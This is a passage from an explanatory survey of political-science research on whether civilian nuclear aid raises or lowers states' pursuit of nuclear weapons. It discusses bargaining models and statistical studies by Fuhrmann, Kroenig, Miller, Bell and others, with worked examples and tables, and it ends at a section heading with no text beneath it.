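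In another invented example, two states divide something worth 100 a year, and the weaker one now gets 30. With a bomb it could insist on 50. If building the bomb costs the equivalent of 12 a year, the state would end up with 38, so it has a reason to build. Any offer between 38 and 50 would leave both sides better off than a bomb would, because the 12 wouldn't be spent on building it. If the bomb cost 25 a year, the state wouldn't build it anyway, and the rival would have no reason to pay.

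The compensation has to continue because the state keeps its ability to build weapons. After a single large benefit, it would have the same reasons to build the next year. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post on an early version of the model, explains that the state expects compensation in every period and that the rival gets another period without a nuclear-armed opponent in return. The rival doesn't stop providing compensation because the state would then start building. A finished reactor is therefore a weak form of compensation, since the supplier can't easily take it back. Fuel deliveries and maintenance are closer to what the model requires.

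In a 2016 talk at Stanford, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel gave two main reasons why deals can still fail. A state that expects to lose its ability to build weapons will also expect the benefits to stop at that point, so it may build while it can. And a rival that is unsure how close the state is to a weapon, or whether it could build one at all, may offer too little.

Nuclear technology is an awkward thing to offer in such a deal because it reduces the cost of building weapons. Oil or money wouldn't do this, at least not so directly. If aid brings that cost down from 12 to 5 in the example, the least the state will accept rises from 38 to 45, so the supplier must offer more next year to keep it from building. If the cost gets too low, as Duck of Minerva points out, the rival loses interest in making concessions and has more reason to attack. Spaniel argues that states sometimes gain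 by making their own nuclear options more expensive, since a rival is then more willing to deal with them.

Coe and Vaynman add the possibility of cheating in secret. In their model the rival makes more generous offers and the state promises not to arm. When the rival relies on its own intelligence, a deal can hold only if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(W − P) − k**

The left side is what a state stands to lose by cheating. G is the surplus the two states gain by avoiding an arms race or a war (Coe and Vaynman call it S), λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival notices a round that fails. The right side is the temptation to cheat, where W is the state's payoff once armed, P is its payoff after punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. δ discounts future payoffs.

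Suppose that G is 20, W − P is 40 and k is 1, and ignore the discount. If each round has a 10 percent chance of success, the rival needs to notice only about 6 percent of failed attempts. If civilian training doubles the chance of success to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the rival needs to notice about 19 percent of them. Coe and Vaynman likewise conclude, more generally, that states more proficient in nuclear technology need closer monitoring. Technology that also has civilian uses makes monitoring harder, because cheating looks more like compliance.

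Inspections can make a deal possible when a state is tempted to cheat, but they may also reveal more than the state wants to show. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation. But a government may fear how the inspectors' home countries will use the information. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

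Civilian nuclear facilities are relatively easy to inspect. Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants are usually large and few, and they are safer to open to inspectors when civilian firms run them and they hold no military secrets. Work on the bomb itself is harder to inspect because it can take place at almost any military base and look like a test of ordinary explosives. Civilian aid with inspections should therefore best support a deal in an open country whose armed forces have no part in the nuclear program.

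### Rewards for threatening to build

In Spaniel's model, a state gets concessions only if it could build a bomb and might plausibly do so. This gives governments a reason to acquire some capacity and let others worry about it, even if they would rather not have the weapon.

Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, begins with a 1975 CIA assessment, which found that several American allies had used the prospect of a bomb to win concessions. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had asked for military aid and stronger defense commitments, and Japan had bargained for the return of Okinawa. The CIA expected such cases to become more common, and Volpe adds Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia over the next four decades. As Volpe describes them, the early demands were for security and territory rather than reactors, which fits the security model and suggests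 that civilian technology was not what these allies most wanted in return for restraint.

Volpe thinks a state's bargaining position is best when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Before that, its threat to build weapons isn't very credible, and afterward it has increasing trouble convincing others that it will stop in return for concessions. *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) argues instead that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since a state with its first enrichment plant has usually left the rudimentary stage and may still be years from a bomb, although Volpe's is about when a state can extract the most and the other is about when any agreement can hold.

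Demand for weapons is harder to measure when a government starts a nuclear program partly to trade it away. Researchers may code the government as pursuing a weapon and then treat the eventual deal as proof that benefits reduced its desire for one. Volpe doubts that states build expensive nuclear facilities "simply to accumulate negotiating chips", but he thinks governments often have several aims at once, which change over time.

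Offering every state the same benefits would avoid rewarding threats, but it would also give most states more than they need to give up weapons. In Verdier's model, a state gives them up only if the benefits are worth at least z − c − d, where z measures its rivalry with a neighbor, c is the cost of building weapons and d is the penalty for refusing the deal. A uniform offer would have to be large enough for the most threatened state. Verdier concludes that a supplier can spend less by offering modest benefits to everyone through a treaty, adding security guarantees for states that need more, and leaving out and punishing those that would require too much. But the extra benefits then go to the states with the strongest reasons to want a bomb, which gives a government that would have accepted the treaty alone some reason to appear to be one of them.

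## Statistical studies that link civilian assistance to weapons programs

Civilian aid could in theory raise or lower the number of weapons programs. Since 2004 political scientists have tried to find out which effect was larger in practice by comparing most of the world's countries over several decades. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) started much of the debate by reporting that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programs and to acquire nuclear weapons.

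That finding counts against the hope that civilian benefits would leave fewer governments trying to build weapons. It is weaker evidence about how much governments wanted weapons. One objection to the finding is that a government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for reactors and training.

### How a country-year study works

These studies use a large table in which each row is one country in one year, such as Pakistan in 1971. The row records whether the country started a weapons program or got its first weapon that year, and what nuclear help it had received by then. It also records other factors that might matter, such as income, heavy industry, rivals, nuclear-armed allies and type of government. A country leaves the table once the event being studied has happened.

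*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) uses 5,901 observations from 156 countries, covering 1945 to 2000. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, or about one for every 650 observations. Much of the difficulty in this research comes from having so few events to explain.

A common tool is the hazard model, which estimates the risk that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. In the version Kroenig uses, each characteristic of a country multiplies that risk:

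**h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)**

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk, each x is a characteristic, and each β is a number the model estimates from the data. If x₁ is 1 for countries that received a certain kind of aid and 0 for the rest, and β₁ is 2.09, aid multiplies the risk by exp(2.09), or about 8. Researchers often report this as an increase of about 700 percent. The yearly risk is still low after this increase because the starting risk is tiny. A country with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the bomb each year would have about an 8 in 1,000 chance with aid, and its total chance over twenty years would rise from about 2 percent to about 15 percent.

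The other characteristics are controls, so the estimate for aid comes from comparing countries with similar industry, rivals and allies. But the model can't control for unmeasured factors, such as the private wishes of a president or a general.

### Capacity and threat in the first studies

In the first of these studies, published in 2004, Singh and Way found that proliferation was associated with economic development, a threatening environment, the lack of a great-power protector and little involvement in world trade. In 2007, Jo and Gartzke found that security threats and technical capability predicted which states had weapons programs. Neither pair examined foreign assistance, but they established that capacity and threat both matter, so anyone studying assistance has to control for both. A country that is building steel mills and power stations is more likely to buy a reactor and also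 more able to build a bomb, even if the reactor doesn't help it do so.

The usual measures of capacity are crude. Kroenig counts a country as industrially capable if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. States above that threshold had about thirty times the risk of getting the bomb, a larger effect than he finds for any kind of aid. But the measure doesn't distinguish a country with experienced plutonium chemists from one with none. Sagan complains in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that political scientists have often neglected basic technical facts about the fuel cycle that determine how quickly a state could build a weapon. If the controls miss part of a country's nuclear skill, the estimated effect of foreign aid may include the effect of skill the country already had.

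### Fuhrmann on civilian agreements

Fuhrmann assembled data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving this aid were more likely to begin weapons programs and more likely to complete them. Both effects were stronger for countries that faced security threats, which he measured by their military disputes. He added short case studies of India and Pakistan.

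Aid that governments usually regarded as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research or power reactor, was also associated with a higher risk of proliferation. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist and that suppliers should reconsider how much civilian nuclear assistance they give. In a draft abstract of March 2009, he wrote that cooperation "helps explain" why some countries pursue and acquire weapons. In the version published that summer, he claimed that cooperation "leads to" the spread of weapons. He developed the argument in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*.

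The number of agreements is an imprecise measure of assistance, because one agreement may cover a complete power station and another a few fellowships, and some lead to no deliveries. A government with many agreements probably also has a large nuclear program, much of which it may have built itself. Some of the apparent effect of foreign help could therefore come from the country's own commitment to nuclear technology.

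The finding about threats is more informative because it offers a clue about how aid might work. In the earlier illustrative example, a government without aid starts a weapons program only if it values the bomb at more than 137.5. Aid with weak detection and little dependence lowers that threshold to 75. A threatened government that values the bomb at 100 would therefore start a program only with aid, while a secure government that values it at 20 would not start one in either case.

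Temptation should produce this pattern, since aid would make a difference mainly where the desire for a weapon was already strong. If reactor programs alone created a strong desire for weapons, some countries without enemies should have started weapons programs after receiving aid, and the link should depend less on threats. A small increase in desire is harder to rule out, because it would also push only governments that were already close to starting a weapons program.

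Civilian benefits could also have slightly reduced states' desire for weapons under Fuhrmann's result, since a lower cost can increase the number of programs even as demand falls. But the result is evidence against a reduction large enough to outweigh the lower cost.

### Kroenig on sensitive assistance

Kroenig studied only sensitive assistance, meaning help directly related to bomb material or design. He excluded reactors, fuel services, uranium mining and scientific exchanges, and required at least two sources to confirm each case.

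He argues that this help removes four obstacles. A working design saves the recipient from inventing one. Visiting experts pass on skills that engineers can't get from documents, which is why Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully running. Imported technology can be cheaper than a domestic effort, and sometimes suppliers charge almost nothing. A state that gets its facilities quickly may also be close to a bomb before other governments can organize against it. By the time American intelligence understood how much France had helped Israel, the United States had few ways left to stop it.

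Twelve countries received such help by 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had the bomb by then. That is a quarter of the recipients, compared with about 4 percent of the other countries. (North Korea tested its first device in 2006, after the data end.)

The table shows how much sensitive assistance multiplies the risk of getting the bomb in each of Kroenig's main comparisons. The intervals are calculated from his standard errors.

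| Comparison | Rows | Risk multiplied by | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, no controls | 5,901 | 28 | 4 to 179 |
| All countries, with controls | 5,901 | 8 | 2 to 28 |
| Only countries with a weapons program | 398 | 4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample | 280 | 13 | 1.7 to 96 |

The estimates are all in the same direction, but they are very imprecise. Adding controls cuts the multiplier from 28 to 8, so much of the raw correlation arose because recipients were more industrialized and more threatened than other countries.

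The estimate for countries that already had a weapons program is the most useful for separating capacity from desire. By Jo and Gartzke's coding, all eighteen of these governments had wanted a bomb enough to start work on one. Those with sensitive assistance were about four times as likely to get a bomb in a given year as those without it. The difference therefore probably has more to do with what they could build than with whether they wanted to.

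The result depends heavily on China, Israel and Pakistan. It remains statistically significant if Kroenig removes any one of them, but not if he removes any two. He says this is unsurprising, since only one successful recipient is then left. That's fair, but it also means that a historian who revised the accounts of two of these programs could undo the finding.

Kroenig also treats sensitive assistance as yes-or-no, which hides large differences. Israel got a plutonium-producing reactor, a reprocessing plant, a weapon design and seats at French nuclear tests. Iraq and Taiwan also count as recipients, although he describes the help they received as "little". He cites Egypt as a country that failed because suppliers kept turning it down, but his list has France helping it with reprocessing from 1980.

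From these results he concludes that scholars should worry less about which states want nuclear weapons and more about which can build them. His own estimates don't support that very well. In the main model, an enduring rival multiplies the risk by about 11, more than sensitive assistance does, and a nuclear-armed ally cuts it by more than 80 percent. Both estimates are less certain than the one for assistance, but imprecise estimates from nine cases are a poor reason to think that demand matters little.

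### The reactor result in Kroenig's notes

In a test reported only in a note, Kroenig added a variable for whether a country had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor. Countries with such help were less likely to get nuclear weapons in every model he tried, and the difference was statistically significant in some. This finding is closer to the original hope of Atoms for Peace than any of his main results. He suggests that the NPT bargain may be working, with countries giving up the chance to build weapons in return for help with research and energy.

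This seems to contradict Fuhrmann, who found that even reactors raised the risk. But Fuhrmann looked at program starts as well as finished weapons, while Kroenig tested only who got the bomb. Research reactors also went to dozens of countries that never showed interest in weapons, and a yes-or-no variable gives each the same weight as India.

The timing of the first bombs also lowers Kroenig's result. The Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949 and Britain in 1952, before Eisenhower's speech and any real trade in reactors. Both count as countries that got the bomb without foreign help on a reactor, though they could hardly have bought one. China, Israel and Pakistan did receive foreign reactors, but they also received sensitive assistance, which can account for their success in the model instead. Only India and South Africa got the bomb with foreign reactors and without any sensitive assistance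 on Kroenig's list. Two countries are too few to show that reactors have no effect, let alone that they reduce the risk.

Even a real negative link would not show that reactors had changed anyone's mind. In other tests, Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to get nuclear weapons. Many members may have been like the peaceful countries on Verdier's list, in which case having a reactor is only a sign that a country wasn't going to build a bomb. His explanation also describes a trade, which a government can accept while wanting the weapon as much as before.

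### Brown and Kaplow on IAEA projects

Governments give bilateral aid for their own reasons, which makes its effects hard to isolate. Studying the IAEA's technical cooperation program partly avoids this problem, because the agency has no rivals to weaken or allies to arm, although its members influence its decisions. Member states apply to the program for training, equipment and expert advice on subjects that range from cancer treatment and crop breeding to uranium processing.

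Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation projects from 1972 to 2000. It found that projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, counted separately from the rest, predicted weapons programs. When the same models included bilateral agreements of the kind Fuhrmann had counted, those agreements were no longer statistically significant. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in their introduction to the journal issue that carried the study, list this among the findings that "run strongly counter to intuition", because technical cooperation is one of the agency's core activities.

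It is less surprising if the danger comes from know-how. A government gets something it values from a radiotherapy project but learns little about bomb material. From a fuel-cycle project, its engineers may learn to handle uranium or irradiated fuel. If aid mainly works by making weapons easier to build, the link to weapons programs should come from fuel-cycle projects. But the same pattern would appear if governments planning a weapon chose the projects most useful to them. The agency's neutrality removes some of the bias from suppliers favoring friendly states, but recipients still decide what to ask for.

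Fuhrmann's agreements may also have lost statistical significance because countries with many bilateral agreements tend to have many IAEA projects as well, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The later starting date adds to the problem. By 1972 India had already received the Cirus reactor, and any government that wanted weapons because of civilian aid in the 1950s or 1960s probably had a program already. Bilateral aid may therefore have had an effect in the early years that the later data can't show.

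### Did aid lead to programs, or programs to aid?

Suppose aid has no effect, and that 20 of 100 countries have leaders who want a bomb. Half of those 20 start a weapons program with or without aid. The 20 also try harder to get nuclear technology, so 16 of them receive aid, compared with 24 of the other 80. Of the 40 countries with aid, 8 start programs, or 20 percent. Of the 60 without it, 2 do, or about 3 percent. To a researcher who couldn't see what the leaders wanted, aid would appear to multiply the risk by six.

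Something like this clearly happened with sensitive assistance. In Kroenig's data, 76 percent of the observations for countries with such help show an enduring rivalry, compared with 27 percent of the others. Suppliers also chose these recipients deliberately. The Soviet Union gave China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China to be able to deter one. France gave Israel a weapon design. In cases like these, both supplier and recipient were already thinking about weapons, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how an ordinary power station affects a government's desire for weapons.

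Weapons programs often began before the state received sensitive nuclear assistance. Pakistan's program began in 1972, two years before its first such assistance. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, Iraq's program began three years before and Iran's ten years before, though those two dates are doubtful because they rest partly on civilian purchases. Assistance that came later could still speed up an existing program, which is Kroenig's main claim, but it couldn't have caused the decision to start one.

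Kroenig uses matching to address the selection problem. He pairs each observation of a country that had received sensitive assistance with the most similar observation of a country that hadn't, based on income, industry, rivalry, alliances, type of government and trade. Before matching, 75 percent of the recipients' observations and 23 percent of the others met his test of industrial capacity. After matching, the figures were 75 and 73 percent, and the difference in rivalry had almost disappeared. The estimated effect of assistance rose after matching. Kroenig puts the increase in risk at more than 1,200 percent (his coefficient implies slightly less) and thinks that ignoring selection may have led him to understate the effect.

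I don't think the larger number means much, since the interval around it runs from less than 2 to almost 100. Matching also balances only the characteristics in the data. It treats two countries as alike if they have the same income, the same industry and equally dangerous neighbors, even if only one has leaders who have decided to build a bomb. That country is more likely to ask for a reprocessing plant.

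Fuhrmann estimated two equations together, one for the number of agreements a state had signed and one for whether it started a weapons program. Agreements still predicted programs. A method like this can separate the effect of aid on interest in weapons from the reverse effect only if some factor affects how much aid a country gets and has no other connection to its interest in weapons. A good candidate is hard to think of. In a companion article, Fuhrmann finds that suppliers give civilian aid to strengthen their allies, to build ties with the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. The first two reasons bear directly on how safe the recipient feels, and the third may too.

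These motives bias the results in different directions. An ally of a nuclear power has some protection and so less need for its own bomb. If suppliers favor allies, a simple comparison will make aid look safer than it is. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has more reason to want a bomb, so aid to such countries will look more dangerous than it is. It is impossible to tell from the motives alone which bias is larger.

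Selection could also produce the link with threats. A government with dangerous neighbors has more reason to want a bomb, and a government that wants a bomb has more reason to sign civilian nuclear agreements. Countries with both enemies and many agreements would then start the most weapons programs even if the agreements had no effect.

The case that sensitive assistance helps a determined government finish a bomb seems fairly strong, because the mechanism is clear and the link holds among countries that already had weapons programs. The case that ordinary civilian aid causes governments to start such programs is weaker. *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a critical review of this research, concludes that scholars "still lack robust knowledge" of how civilian nuclear power programs relate to getting the bomb. Within a year, critics including Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010)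 published objections to Fuhrmann's work, theirs in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Miller later found that countries with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons.

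## Statistical studies and critiques that find little or no link

In the summer of 2010, Bluth, Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor objected to Fuhrmann's article in *International Security*, the journal that had published it, and Fuhrmann replied. Kroenig had already found, contrary to Fuhrmann, that countries with foreign help on a reactor were less likely to get the bomb. A year after this exchange, Sagan's questions for future research still included whether the civilian nuclear industry restrains states or makes it easier for them to build weapons.

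In 2017, Miller counted power reactors instead of nuclear cooperation agreements and found no significant link between nuclear energy programs and weapons programs. He argues that this is because reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but also help other governments notice and punish the attempt. If he is right, nuclear power restrained some governments without reducing their desire for the bomb.

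### Fifteen weapons programs

Miller's main data run from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000. For each country and year, he recorded whether a power reactor was running or under construction and whether the country began pursuing a weapon the following year. Looking a year ahead reduces the risk of blaming a reactor for a weapons program that came before it. He left out research reactors because many countries that had them never went further, and because the current policy debate is about the spread of power reactors in the Middle East.

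By Way's coding, twenty-eight countries began building power reactors or inherited them and never pursued a weapon. Several of them had reason to feel threatened, including Finland, Japan and both Germanys. Five more countries (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) started their weapons programs before their power reactors, so the reactors can't have caused the programs.

In the raw data, however, countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance per year of starting a weapons program, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. These percentages imply about 4 starts in 780 country-years with a reactor and 11 in 5,418 without one. The table shows how much the comparison changes if one country is moved to the other group. The first four rows use the same totals of country-years, and the last counts only reactors that were already running.

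| Treatment of the cases | Starts with a reactor | Yearly rate | Starts without | Yearly rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Miller reports them | 4 | 0.51% | 11 | 0.20% | 2.5 |
| Iran's start removed | 3 | 0.38% | 11 | 0.20% | 1.9 |
| Iran moved to the group without reactors | 3 | 0.38% | 12 | 0.22% | 1.7 |
| A fifth country moved to the group with reactors | 5 | 0.64% | 10 | 0.18% | 3.5 |
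| Running reactors only | 1 | 0.17% | 14 | 0.25% | 0.7 |

Iran's inclusion in the group with reactors is doubtful. Construction at Bushehr began in 1975 but stopped during the war with Iraq, and Iran started its weapons program during that war. Without Iran, the rate for countries with reactors falls by a quarter.

A change in the other direction is also defensible. Miller lists five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) whose energy programs came before their weapons programs, but his rate implies only four. The one-year gap may explain the difference, because a reactor begun in the same year as a weapons program wouldn't count.

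If reactors made no difference, about two of the fifteen starts should have fallen in the country-years with reactors. By chance, four or more would fall there about 11 percent of the time, three or more about 29 percent, and five or more about 3 percent. A difference of one country can therefore determine whether the raw comparison looks like a coincidence or is statistically significant.

### What the regressions can rule out

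Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, so Miller ran nine regressions, testing three measures of an energy program with each of three sets of controls. The measures were whether a country had a reactor running or under construction, whether it had one running, and how many it had running. One set of controls accounted only for the passage of time, another covered industry and income, and the third covered political conditions such as rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, trade and type of government.

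In seven of Miller's nine models, the estimated effect of an energy program on starting a weapons program was negative, but none of the nine estimates differed significantly from zero. The two positive estimates both used the broadest measure, which was having a reactor running or under construction. With no controls except time, this multiplied the odds of starting a weapons program by about 2.7, which was close to statistical significance. When Miller controlled for industry and income, the figure fell to 1.4. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about 7.

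He deliberately did not control for cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance, home-grown nuclear skills or NPT membership. These may be the routes by which an energy program leads to a bomb, so controlling for them could hide a real effect. Leaving them out should have made a link easier to find. He also found no significant result when he added some of them back, looked only at the years after 1968, or used the codings by Bleek and by Jo and Gartzke with controls for industry and income.

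A statistically insignificant result can still be compatible with a large effect. Miller's figures for the model that controls only for time imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.9 to almost 9. When he drops Iran, the estimate falls to about 2.1 and is no longer close to significance, but the interval still reaches about 8. Miller grants that weapons programs are too rare for a powerful test, but argues that if reactors had a large effect, the estimates should still be large and positive, whereas most of his are small and negative. His argument works well against the claim that reactors usually lead to bombs, but less well against the claim that they raise the risk by half.

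A reactor might also help a government that has already decided to build a bomb. Of the nine countries that had an energy program by the end of their pursuit of weapons, four got the bomb (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa). So did three of the eight without one (China, Israel and North Korea). The success rates are 44 percent with an energy program and 37.5 percent without, or 50 and about 29 percent if North Korea counts as having one. With Bleek's coding of weapons programs and North Korea counted as having none, the countries without energy programs got the bomb more often, at 60 percent against 50.

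Seventeen programs are too few to settle this. Countries without energy programs succeeded three times out of eight, so countries with energy programs would have had to succeed eight times out of nine for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level in the usual one-sided test.

### Suspicion and sanctions

Miller thinks two political effects roughly cancel the technical advantage of an energy program.

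The first is that other governments are more likely to notice a weapons program when a country has a power reactor. Miller used declassified American intelligence assessments that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had compared with what historians later learned. Sixty of the assessments concerned countries that Way coded as pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons program in about 15 percent of cases when the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and in about 52 percent when it had none.

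The assessments of countries with reactors were hardly more accurate, though. Miller's percentages imply that analysts were right in 10 of 27 cases with a reactor and 11 of 33 without one. They overestimated 13 of the 27 programs, compared with 5 of the 33. Reactors seem to have made American analysts more suspicious but not much better informed. A leader deciding whether to start a program might find suspicion nearly as discouraging as detection. But declassified assessments may not be typical, since officials choose which ones to release. The difference in underestimates also stops being significant when Miller counts only running reactors.

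The United States also had sanctions in force more often against countries with energy programs, in 29 percent of the years when they were pursuing a weapon, compared with about 9 percent for countries without such programs. The difference remained after Miller accounted for whether the country was an American ally or adversary, and for the stricter laws that Congress passed in the late 1970s. It may be due to better intelligence, or to the United States having more to withhold from a country that was buying reactors and fuel.

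The second effect is that sanctions harm such a country more, because they can shut down part of its electricity supply. Miller does not test this statistically. His evidence comes from four countries friendly to the United States, which he describes as easy cases for his argument.

Sweden is the most instructive of the four. It set up its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, since making electricity would also produce plutonium. By the early 1960s the heavy water in its reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. Sweden also had too few reactors to justify a reprocessing plant on civilian grounds before 1975. In 1963 its nuclear officials concluded that light water reactors made more financial sense, but these needed American fuel, which came with inspections. The United States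 kept the price of that fuel low to encourage such choices. Building a weapon would then have put Sweden's energy program at risk.

Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over Taiwan's nuclear program. Most thought Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Washington was also threatening Taiwan's security ties and foreign aid, so it is hard to know how much the fuel mattered by itself.

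Dependence didn't stop the four countries that got the bomb while they had nuclear energy programs. France faced no American sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other priorities came first. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb.

### Restraint without a loss of interest

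In the earlier rule for starting a program, suspicion raises q and the threat to the power supply raises B, but neither lowers V, the weapon's value to the government.

Miller comes close to saying that some states with civilian nuclear programs still wanted weapons. He writes that Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden "arguably would have acquired nuclear weapons" without timely intelligence and American sanctions or threats of them. Those measures wouldn't have been necessary if the governments had come to prefer reactors to bombs. He also reports that twenty-one countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities but didn't build weapons, and that fifteen of them had nuclear energy programs. Some may have had purely commercial reasons, but others were probably hedging, which suggests that they still saw some value in being able to build weapons.

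Miller's closest statistical test of demand looks at whether states explored nuclear weapons, the earliest stage in Way's coding. If civilian benefits satisfied governments, those with power reactors should have been less likely to explore weapons, but Miller found no significant effect on exploration either. Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia all considered weapons before they began building power reactors, and none went on to pursue them. Satisfaction with civilian benefits, dependence or a change in their security could each explain this.

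Dependence may weaken as the market changes. Miller warned in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a Belfer Center policy brief on his findings, that the decline of the American nuclear industry threatened the restraints he had described. American firms had won export orders for only four of the roughly sixty reactors then under construction, and Russia had become the dominant supplier. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the spread of weapons depends on suppliers, buyers and the states that block sales, and that the conditions that let the United States and the Soviet Union block sales may be eroding. Miller thinks Washington might be able to use its power over trade, finance and military aid instead, as it did to pressure Iran before the 2015 nuclear deal.

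### Programs without help, and help that got in the way

Other scholars doubt that foreign help matters as much to a weapons program as Fuhrmann and Kroenig believe. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines countries that developed gas centrifuges on their own. According to Miller's summary, most of them did so undetected. If a state of modest skill can enrich uranium by itself, foreign training helps it less than the temptation argument assumes. Many states that could build a bomb this way have not tried, so something other than a lack of help must be holding them back.

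Kemp's argument is also a problem for Miller. If reactors attract spies and inspectors, a government determined to get a bomb has good reason to avoid them. Seven of the seventeen countries on Miller's list never had a power reactor while pursuing weapons. Some of them may have avoided reactors for this reason, which would make reactors look safer in his data than they are. Miller considers whether countries with energy programs were instead easier to influence or less interested in weapons to begin with. He replies that they traded less and were less likely to receive American aid, which should have made them harder to pressure. But they were also more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally, and so had less need for a bomb.

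Miller also cites Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery among the critics of research that links nuclear supply to proliferation. Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that weapons programs often move slowly because political leaders interfere with their scientists. A badly run program may gain little from imported equipment. Montgomery goes further in *Stop Helping Me* (2013), arguing that nuclear assistance can hold a program back. Engineers might, for example, wait for foreign machines they don't understand when they could be learning to build simpler ones.

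This seems to conflict with Kroenig's finding that sensitive assistance raised a weapons program's chance of success. Both could be true if the result depends on who receives the help, because aid could speed up some programs and slow others, leaving an average effect close to zero. Either way, the evidence is about states' capacity to build weapons, since a leader whose program is stuck may want the bomb as much as ever.

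### How far to trust any of the predictors

By 2016, statistical studies had reported over thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation, more than the number of weapons programs they were meant to explain. That year, Mark Bell tested thirty-one of them in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*. Solingen and Malnight (2023) describe his three methods and add their own criticisms in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*.

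Bell first re-estimated each predictor's effect in many models, varying the other variables to see whether the effect persisted. He then fitted models to some of the data and checked how well they predicted the rest. Such prediction is difficult because countries so rarely start weapons programs. In Miller's data, predicting that no country would ever start one would be right in 99.8 percent of country-years. Finally, Bell used random forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data into groups and can find combinations of conditions that ordinary regressions miss. No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the published models did little better than an extremely simple one.

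Bell's result undermines confidence in Fuhrmann's positive finding, but it doesn't show that civilian aid is harmless. Solingen and Malnight stress that a weak correlation doesn't prove a variable has no effect. They blame some of the weak results on poor measures. For example, researchers use trade as a share of the economy to judge whether a country's leaders favor openness, but South Korea's Park Chung-hee adopted an outward-looking strategy in 1964, when the country still traded very little.

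They prefer the explanation in Solingen's earlier work that governments that tie their political survival to the world economy tend to give up weapons programs. If that's correct, access to foreign markets could reduce interest in the bomb in a way that a reactor alone would not. However, the evidence comes from comparisons of individual countries, and they concede that such studies can have some of the same faults as statistical ones.

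The answer may also depend on the period. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow fitted models to a moving window of years and tested them on other periods. He found that the causes of proliferation have shifted over the nuclear age. A single estimate for 1954 to 2000 therefore combines years before the NPT, when few countries had reactors, with years when the treaty was in force and reactors were common.

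The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may account for some of the restraint. CSIS describes a 2016 study by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu that compared similar countries inside and outside the treaty. They estimated that members had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for non-members. They tried to allow for how likely each country was to join, but a government can hide its interest in a bomb, and one with no interest loses nothing by signing.

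Seven countries in Miller's later work on American forecasts appear to fit the original hope that sharing civilian nuclear benefits would reduce states' desire for weapons. According to the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, intelligence estimates in the 1950s wrongly attributed weapons plans to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each. All seven had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States by 1957, and all went on to build power reactors. None pursued a weapon, according to Way's coding.

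Forecasts may have exaggerated some governments' interest in nuclear weapons from the start, so their restraint does not necessarily show that they took reactors instead of bombs, as a supporter of Atoms for Peace could claim. By the 1960s the estimates for West Germany were more accurate. Analysts attributed its restraint to fear of the Soviet reaction, obstacles at home and, later, the views of its allies. They did not cite satisfaction with nuclear power. Miller checked their reasoning against later histories and found it mostly sound, though he thinks they gave too much weight to treaty commitments.

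### How Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right

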